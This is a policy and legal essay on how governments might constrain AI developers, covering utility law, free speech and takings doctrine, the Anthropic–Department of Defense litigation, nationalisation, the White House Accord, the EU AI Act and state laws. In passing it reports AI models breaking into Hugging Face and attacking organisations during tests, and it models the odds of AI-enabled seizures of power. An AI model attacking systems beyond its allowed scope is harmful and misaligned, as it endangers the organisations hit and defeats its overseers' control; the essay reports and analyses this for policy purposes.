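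Economic Security Project's *Public Options* compares nine governments and finds four approaches: paying companies to provide AI, collaborating through networks, fusing state and corporate efforts, and building true public options. The differences matter because Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) defines public AI by affordable access, public control over development, and a commitment to permanently maintain the public goods it produces. A government that bought Developer A's model for its citizens would meet only the first condition. Outsiders could inspect a publicly run model more easily, but the benefits claimant would still need reasons and a fair hearing. New America's *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical* (2026) summarises a warning by Akash Kapur and Arvind Narayanan against treating AI solely as infrastructure.

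### Making companies sell what they use themselves

The rival company still has no clear right to use the in-house model, because a duty to serve normally covers only what a business offers to the public. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule comes closer to providing one, since it requires a provider to treat outside customers no worse than its own products. If Developer A's coding assistant ran on the in-house model, makers of competing assistants could demand the same access. But it isn't clear that any outside customer would be in a similar position to Developer A's researchers if they were the only ones using the model.

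Cotra tentatively suggests closing this gap by requiring AI companies to sell anyone access to any model they use internally, with a third party checking compliance. This would address the danger that worries her, because a company cannot build a large private lead with a tool that its competitors can also buy. But the rule would need others to support it. Otherwise, a developer could charge $1 million per query, or reserve 95% of its computing capacity for its own staff, and still say that the model was on sale.

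Suppose tests show that the in-house model can disable hospital computers and that its safeguards often fail. Cotra does not mention an exception for dangerous models, so Developer A would have to sell the model to anyone or stop using it. Stopping has some merit, because a model that is too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to run inside a company. But Developer A could discover the danger only by using the model, so the rule must at least allow testing before sale. A strict version of the rule would also obstruct defensive work. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models, and the rule would have allowed that research only if they were willing to sell the same models to potential attackers.

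A government may also forbid a developer from selling its models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, calls this a licensing regime. NDTV's *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it had to shut both models down for everyone. A duty to sell to anyone would have contradicted the June order, though Anthropic was selling a successor to Fable 5 by November.

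An exception for dangerous models creates a different problem, because the most capable models, which are the reason for Cotra's rule, are also the most likely to qualify. If Developer A could apply the exception itself, it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of its best model. It would be better for an independent body to grant short exemptions and restrict internal use in return, for example by allowing safety tests but not research on the company's next model. The body could also require the company to give vetted competitors access to the model. This would serve much of the rule's purpose, but it would be a licensing system, and it would need inspectors who understand the models nearly as well as the company does.

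### A power for legislatures, a duty for companies

The two Supreme Court cases that support this kind of regulation both concern what a legislature may do. In the 1870s, nine firms controlled the Chicago grain elevators that handled much of the Midwest's harvest, and they agreed on prices. Illinois set a maximum price. Ira Munn and George Scott charged more, and a court fined them $100. They argued that the law took their property without due process.

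They lost by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Waite reasoned that people who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it. He acknowledged that a legislature might abuse this power, but said that people "must resort to the polls, not to the courts" for protection.

*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) extended states' power to regulate prices beyond traditional utilities. During the Depression, a New York board set the retail price of milk at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, and the state convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. It held that the businesses a state may regulate in the public interest are not a closed category, and that states may generally adopt any reasonable economic policy.

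Under *Nebbia*, Congress or a state does not have to prove that AI models resemble railways before regulating them. But neither case says that a legislature must act. If a legislature did nothing about Developer A, the newspaper would also have to follow Waite's advice and resort to the polls. Utility law imposes many duties, but they fall on the company. Under *Jackson*, being regulated as a utility would not make the company a state actor. Courts can also strike down prices as unconstitutional if they are so low that they effectively confiscate a utility's property, but customers have no constitutional right to a lower price.

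Courts created some of the oldest duties, including the innkeeper's, without a statute, and Narechania and Sitaraman think judges could apply some of these tools to AI in the same way. The newspaper could therefore ask a court to treat Developer A like an innkeeper. If the newspaper won, the duty would still fall on Developer A, not on the government.

A legislature can write a duty for government into a utility statute. The US Communications Act requires the Federal Communications Commission to finish investigating a complaint about a telephone company's charges or practices within five months. A court can enforce a deadline like that under *SUWA*. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to an FTC rule, because companies would surely challenge the FTC's authority. If Congress passed a neutrality law with a similar deadline, the newspaper could insist on a decision.

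Licensing might also strengthen a constitutional claim. If a state let only Developer A sell AI models and then ignored complaints from the developer's customers, those customers could rely on Justice Brennan's dissent in *DeShaney*, though a majority of the Court has never adopted his view.

### Captured regulators and protected incumbents

Regulated companies have strong reasons to influence their regulators. The Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid $4.3 million to a man shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator, in return for official favours. He denied wrongdoing and died before trial. Bribery is unusual. Regulators can also fail because they lack staff or have outdated instructions. *Rethinking State Regulators in Climate and Affordability Agendas* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that state utility commissions need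 upgrading, and in some cases redesigning, to serve the public interest.

Regulation can protect established companies even when nobody is corrupt. From 1938 to 1978, the federal board that licensed American airlines admitted no new major carriers to the main interstate routes. The minimum milk price upheld in *Nebbia* helped producers and made milk more expensive for poor families. An AI licence that only a company with Developer A's resources could obtain would have a similar effect, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects that large developers want that effect.

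Sitaraman replies that a rule may benefit businesses without resulting from capture, because much of utility law protects one business from another. That is true of a rule that helps start-ups buy access to models, but it does not answer the airline example. The risk of capture depends heavily on the regulatory tool. Licensing and price-setting give officials something valuable to hand out, so companies will spend a great deal to influence them. Companies have much less to gain from capturing officials who enforce a common API or a ban on unfair refusals.

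### Innovation and the speed of change

Utilities have a reputation for being slow to try new things. In the podcast introduction *Why can't utilities innovate?*, Roberts (2026) writes that every US electric utility wants to be "third in line" to adopt a new grid technology. A company with a guaranteed return has little to gain from taking a risk. If a price formula gave Developer A the same incentives, its models might improve more slowly.

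The history of the telephone network supports both sides. For decades AT&T, a regulated monopoly, held back innovation by barring customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, and regulators allowed it. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ended the ban, and this access rule let independent firms sell answering machines and modems. Narechania and Sitaraman argue similarly that rules on equal treatment and separation helped new internet applications grow.

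Sitaraman adds that utility law often aimed to speed up construction. In rural electrification, for example, the share of American farms with electricity rose from about one in ten in the mid-1930s to about nine in ten by the early 1950s. Much of the credit belongs to federal loans and customer-owned cooperatives, however, so this is better evidence for public investment than for price regulation. AI developers and their suppliers are already building very quickly, so the more relevant benefit of utility regulation is that start-ups might invest more if they knew a supplier could not suddenly cut them off.

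Another objection is that any restraint on leading American companies will help China. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) sets out and rejects this argument, proposing public AI and utility-style rules as a better route to security. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasts politicians who want to constrain technology companies with those who want to strengthen American leadership and speed adoption. A neutrality rule serves both aims in part, since it restrains developers but makes their models safer for other businesses to adopt. Cotra's rule is harder to defend against the China objection, because "anyone" would include a foreign government's front company.

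Narechania and Sitaraman also respond to the worry that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the products change quickly but the industry's structure does not, and that a government that waits will face companies with more political power to resist. Events since 2024 support their claim about structure more for chips and cloud computing than for models, where the leading sellers have changed places. In such a market, rules that describe a particular product or fix its price would become outdated. A rule against cutting off customers without a good reason would still make sense if Developer A had a completely different product in five years, or if another company had taken its place.

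## Checking the limits on government and the danger of state power

A government that accepts a duty to constrain Developer A still has all its negative duties. A law that restores the newspaper's service could violate Developer A's freedom of speech, take its property or deny it a fair hearing. More fundamentally, opponents of such a duty worry that any control the company loses will pass to officials who command police and soldiers.

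### What *Moody* protects and what it leaves open

In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and required platforms to explain such decisions to the users affected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals courts' rulings on both laws because neither court had considered the full range of services the laws might cover. Justice Kagan's majority opinion added that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed. A state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a fairer balance of opinion.

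The majority did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that only gives users more of what they already click on. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned in a separate opinion whether anyone with free speech rights is making a choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Justice Alito raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose decisions even their creators cannot explain. On this reasoning, an AI developer has a stronger claim to this protection when its staff wrote instructions on how the model should discuss a subject such as abortion than when nobody intended the answer.

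A law about what Developer A's model says is therefore much riskier than a law about whom the company serves. To defend an access law, the state would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which held that Congress could make law schools host military recruiters because hosting them is not speech by the school. Developer A would cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected. The state has the better argument if Developer A sells the same model to thousands of customers and never reads most of what it writes for them.

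A rule that Developer A must give reasons before cutting off a customer should be easier to defend. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether having to explain each decision would unduly burden a platform's expression. Platforms remove millions of posts, while Developer A probably cuts off far fewer customers, so explaining each decision should burden it less.

### Licences and secrecy orders

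Free speech law also affects how a government may license AI models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because these only instruct a machine. They expect courts to treat text that people write with a model as those people's own protected speech. Since the Supreme Court has settled none of this, they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

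A licence that someone needs before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts distrust because it can stop speech before anyone hears it. Drawing on cases about film censorship and protest permits, Mark and Scher identify four safeguards for a licensing scheme:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

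A court would also examine what the licensing tests measure. If the tests apply regardless of the content of speech, the government needs an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. If they target particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, the interest must be compelling and the rule narrowly tailored. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They acknowledge that this precedent applies more readily to biological weapons than to the more abstract danger of losing control of AI. A licence that depended on a model's political balance would conflict directly with *Moody*.

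Banning publication of AI research would be harder still, because the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. To stop Anthropic or OpenAI from publishing how it found weaknesses in cryptography, the government would have to argue that publication itself would create an immediate threat.

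Two legal challenges by xAI, the developer of Grok, have so far left the larger questions open. In 2026 the company challenged Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" on free speech grounds. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July, and a repeal usually ends such a case before a court reaches the constitutional question. Colorado could have argued that it was regulating decisions about jobs or loans, which are conduct rather than speech. That argument is weaker if a law makes a developer change its model's output for everyone.

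xAI also sued over a Minnesota ban on technology that creates fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge refused in September to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

### Property and fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court treated businesses already open to the public differently, so a rule that Developer A must serve the newspaper at its normal price seems fairly unlikely to count as a taking.

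The in-house model is not open to the public, but a query sent over a network is not a physical invasion, so a court would more likely apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). It would weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Paying Developer A a fair price for access would reduce its loss.

An order to hand over the model's weights would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to keep. Companies that had submitted data without such a promise had no claim. A legislature that wants inspectors to examine the in-house model should therefore specify in advance what the inspectors may see and who they may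 share it with.

Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legally protected interest. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh that interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's needs. Mark and Scher expect few due process problems for licensing but want the law to state when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. In 2026 Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense tested what happens when officials act before hearing from the company.

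### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the defence department used Claude or switch it off. With the limits in place, the department gave the company a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

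That autumn the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not addressed. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the department without the restrictions.

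Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum had justified the label, told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

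The dispute went to two courts because it involved two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no basis for expecting sabotage from a supplier that had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the department could choose another supplier.

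Anthropic did worse in the other case, where the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused in April to suspend the second label. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The table draws on Lin's order and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

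| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the department had deployed it, and the department tests each new version | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
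| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because the department needed to act quickly |

Judge Henderson dissented in Washington. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 statute alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception. She also feared that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

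The rulings concern different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one, so they conflict less than they first appear to. But the judges disagree about the department's motive. The majority's account fits the timing, since the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only after the refusal. Lin's account better explains why the department did more than end the contract, and why Michael was still negotiating with a supposed security threat.

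On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. Of the two labels, only the one under the 2018 statute stands unless a court changes that.

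### A check on the state or private lawmaking

Anthropic's supporters can describe the dispute as a private company checking the state. Congress had not banned the two uses, and the company risked billions of dollars in revenue by refusing to allow them. A government that owned its AI supplier would not have faced that refusal.

On the opposite reading, which Gantt shares, a company tried to write public rules by contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

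Both readings exaggerate Anthropic's power. It had no technical way to enforce its limits, it offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said many others would accept his terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not govern the military or protect anyone from surveillance by a different company's model. If one developer had a capability the military could not get elsewhere, its contract terms would work much more like law, and its refusal would be a much stronger check.

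### The case for leaving power in several private hands

The dispute supports a serious argument against any duty to constrain AI developers. The executive would usually carry out such a duty, because it has the staff, secrets and means of coercion. It can already arrest people, tax them and send troops. One of the oldest limits on its power is that it needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who may refuse an unlawful order. Capable AI could replace many of them. If a duty to constrain Developer A also gives the president control of its models, citizens who could have stopped paying the company may instead face a ruler who no longer needs their cooperation.

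The strength of this argument depends on whether private holders of AI can check one another. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of trying to seize power unlawfully in the next decade, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success because the others resist. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If a single public office instead controlled all the models, had the same 10% chance of trying, and would succeed 90% of the time, the risk would be 9%.

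These invented figures make the two risks almost equal, but small changes to the figures make one larger than the other. If resistance cuts each company's chance of success to 5%, the private risk falls to about 2.5%. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the private risk rises to about 23%. The case against a duty is strong while several developers have similar models, but much weaker in Cotra's scenario, where one company is far ahead of everyone else.

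Supporters of a duty can also reply that private ownership doesn't stop the executive from controlling AI. Officials can threaten a company's contracts, licences or mergers until it does what they want. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop a gun rights group because of its views. The measures against Anthropic relied on existing procurement powers, not on a duty to constrain AI developers, and a more precise statute could have limited those powers.

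A duty can also be divided among several bodies, with the legislature setting the rules, an independent regulator applying them, and courts reviewing the results. South Africa's *Glenister* judgment and the German broadcasting cases both required independence from the government for similar reasons. But formal independence may not last, and a regulator whose members fear dismissal adds little protection against a president who can dismiss them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the statute allows removal only for causes such as neglect of duty.

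### Nationalisation

Nationalisation would settle the conflict between Developer A and the state by making the state the owner. It has a respectable precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which the US Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. The Act also created a joint committee of both houses to oversee the commission. If advanced AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it's hard to explain why shareholders should control it. Public ownership could also end a race in which companies neglect safety to stay ahead of one another.

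Nationalisation would even strengthen the newspaper's constitutional case. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for rejecting his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its board. A nationalised Developer A set up the same way could not cut off a newspaper for its opinions. It would also owe customers fair procedure whenever it took away something they were legally entitled to.

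The main objection to nationalisation is that the state would hold every form of power in the dispute. It would own the model, buy its services, regulate its safety and command the people who might misuse it. Customers could sue, but the company would no longer have any reason to refuse the government. The history of nuclear energy also supports this objection. The Atomic Energy Commission later had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split those jobs between two agencies after years of complaints that the promotion weakened the regulation.

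The US president could not nationalise an AI developer without Congress. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. Congress would also have to pay the owners just compensation. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), a case about shipbuilders and aircraft makers, the European Court of Human Rights gave European governments much more latitude in deciding how much to pay for a nationalised company.

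Partial ownership is cheaper but can be worse for accountability. If the government bought 10% of Developer A, it would share in the company's profits and might hesitate to enforce competition law against it. The constitution's negative duties would probably still not apply to the company.

Nationalisation makes most sense for a narrow capability that no private party should have and that several public bodies can supervise. The case for nationalising the model that Developer A sells to newspapers and shops is much weaker, because access rules could deal with most of the harm.

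### A test for any measure

If freedom means that nobody can interfere with you at will, people are no freer when an equally dominant official replaces a dominant company. A measure should therefore reduce private power without giving equal power to one public office. This can be tested by asking what an official could do to a developer or its customers without the agreement of anyone the official doesn't control.

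| Measure | What Developer A loses | What one public office gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and an appeal before a cut-off, enforced by ordinary courts | Freedom to drop customers at will | Almost nothing | Passes |
| A common API | Its hold over customers who cannot easily switch | Influence over a technical standard | Passes |
| A licence at a minister's discretion | Freedom to release models | Power to choose who may sell AI, and on what terms | Fails |
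| A licence from an independent body, with published criteria, a deadline and court review | Freedom to release unsafe models | A limited power to delay or refuse | Passes if the body stays independent |
| Ownership under the president's direction | All control | All control | Fails |

This test overlaps with the legal limits, though no court would strike down a law simply for failing it. The licensing safeguards that Mark and Scher recommend protect speech and also stop an official from using a licence as a threat. A supply chain label that requires proof of deception, as Henderson proposes, gives a defence secretary less leverage than one that can be applied over an honest disagreement about contract terms.

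Limits on state power are hardest to design for emergencies. If a developer's in-house model began attacking hospital computers, the government could not wait a month for several bodies to deliberate before stopping it. A statute could let one official halt the model immediately for up to 14 days and require a court's approval for any extension. The official could not use the model, copy it, or offer to lift the order in exchange for anything.

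## Judging whether a government has done enough

A government accused of neglecting a duty will usually reply that it has already acted. By December 2026, many governments could cite measures such as a pledge that companies had signed, a regulator with new powers or a recent statute. Legislators and voters can apply a demanding standard when judging whether such measures are enough, while courts usually apply a much more lenient one.

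### Five questions

An assessment should start from the evidence of power and ask:

1. Does the measure address the kind of power that the evidence shows?
2. Does it bind the company, so that ignoring it has legal consequences?
3. Can an independent body inspect the company and punish violations?
4. Can the people affected complain and get an answer?
5. Does the government revise the measure as the facts change?

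Adding up the answers to get a total score would be a mistake, because a measure aimed at the wrong kind of power fails however well it does otherwise. A law on dangerous capabilities, even with heavy fines and excellent inspectors, does nothing for a newspaper that has lost access to an AI service. Other weaknesses matter less if something makes up for them. For example, a customer who can sue Developer A has less need of a regulator.

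The assessment should cover everything the government does, not just one statute, because the duty belongs to the government as a whole. A weak pledge may be enough if the government also has a strong competition agency. The assessment should also judge officials by what they knew or should have known at the time. It would be unfair to blame a government for not acting in 2024 on cryptographic weaknesses that AI developers found in 2026, but doing nothing after the developers reported them would have been hard to defend.

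### Why courts ask for less

Under Germany's ban on insufficient protection, judges step in only if protection is absent, plainly unsuitable or far too weak. They hold back partly because a government can usually protect people in several ways. A legislature could help the newspaper with a right of appeal, a common API or a publicly run model, and a judge who insisted on one of them would be making a political choice. Developer A has rights too, so if a court demands the maximum protection for the newspaper, the legislature may be unable to provide it without violating those rights. Judges also see one complainant at a time, usually after the harm has happened, when the right precaution looks obvious.

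These reasons are weaker when a judge examines how the government made its decision. A judge doesn't need expertise in AI to notice that a ministry never asked what an in-house model could do.

South Africa's Constitutional Court goes further by asking whether the state's measures are reasonable. In *Grootboom* (2000), several hundred people were living on a sports field near Cape Town, many under plastic sheeting, after the authorities evicted them from nearby land. The state had a large programme to build permanent houses, but the Court found a breach because the programme offered nothing to people in desperate need in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a government with an extensive AI safety programme could still fail someone who lost her benefits because of a model's recommendation. But the Court was applying a constitutional right to housing that expressly requires "reasonable" measures,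 and many constitutions have no such wording.

Under the more lenient German standard, a government can win in court and still do badly on most of the five questions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company should have: internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

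The Accord set no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for building technical safeguards |
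| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards, and "aim to" convene the board committee to check compliance |

No date requires the auditors to finish their work.

The Accord addresses one kind of power that sales figures don't measure. Its controls apply during training as well as after release, so they would cover Developer A's in-house model. They would not affect the developer's prices, market share or freedom to drop customers.

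Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). It could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat that as a deceptive practice. A company that openly abandoned the Accord would avoid this risk.

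Independence is another weakness. Each company hires its own auditor, and the government is represented by a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). One vice-chair, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum that justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The force has told developers to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on federal contracts may well obey, but their obedience would then depend on officials' goodwill, and no published rule or court would limit what those officials could demand.

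None of the four layers gives outsiders a way to complain. The Accord does provide for revision, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. It also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. If Congress codified them, newcomers might have to meet standards that the largest companies had written for themselves.

The vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of trusting companies so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal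 Communications Commission, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

Narayanan's argument is strongest on flexibility, because companies can change internal controls faster than Congress can amend a statute. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The Accord will add more if the auditors publish their findings and companies delay releases when the findings are bad, but the published commitments include neither.

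A presidential order of 2 June led to a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, but the government has kept it secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a review is independent or effective if they don't know its terms.

### The EU's AI Act

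The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), or order it to withdraw a model from the market (Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

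The EU AI Act binds companies and covers some of the right dangers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The European Commission says developers must also notify it when they know they are developing such a model. If Developer A intended to sell its strongest model in Europe, officials could learn of the model well before any customer did.

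It is less clear what happens if the company never sells the model, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The first major enforcement effort may depend on that exclusion. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies questions in October, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first test of the rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

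*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that view prevails, the Act will cover some of the danger from unreleased models. Otherwise, a developer could avoid much of the Act by keeping its most capable model in-house.

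The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission can answer that it spent the year before August 2026 in technical discussions with developers to improve how they manage risk. Those discussions may have helped, but did not prevent the summer's incidents.

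The Act does better than the Accord on complaints. Gao describes separate channels for members of the public, for businesses that build on a model, and for whistleblowers. But a complaint can only lead to enforcement of the Act's own rules, and none of them prohibits dropping a newspaper as a customer.

The benefits claimant should gain more, because the Act's high-risk category includes systems that help public agencies decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The agency and its supplier will have to provide for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be. Postponing the rules may be a sensible response to missing standards, but it leaves the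 claimant without the Act's most useful protections for another year.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who are whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

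One provision of California's law suits the case of Developer A's in-house model. It requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. The provision directly covers internal use, which the EU's research exclusion may put out of regulators' reach, but it relies on the company to do the assessment.

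New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature first approved. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns $1 million in less than an hour. The damage a state lawsuit would do to its reputation may worry it more than the fine.

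Supporters value these laws because they turn voluntary practices into legal duties without telling engineers how to build a model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a company largely writes the plan that the state then enforces. SB 53 also doesn't require the outside audit that companies have promised under the Accord. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power. A California agency must recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

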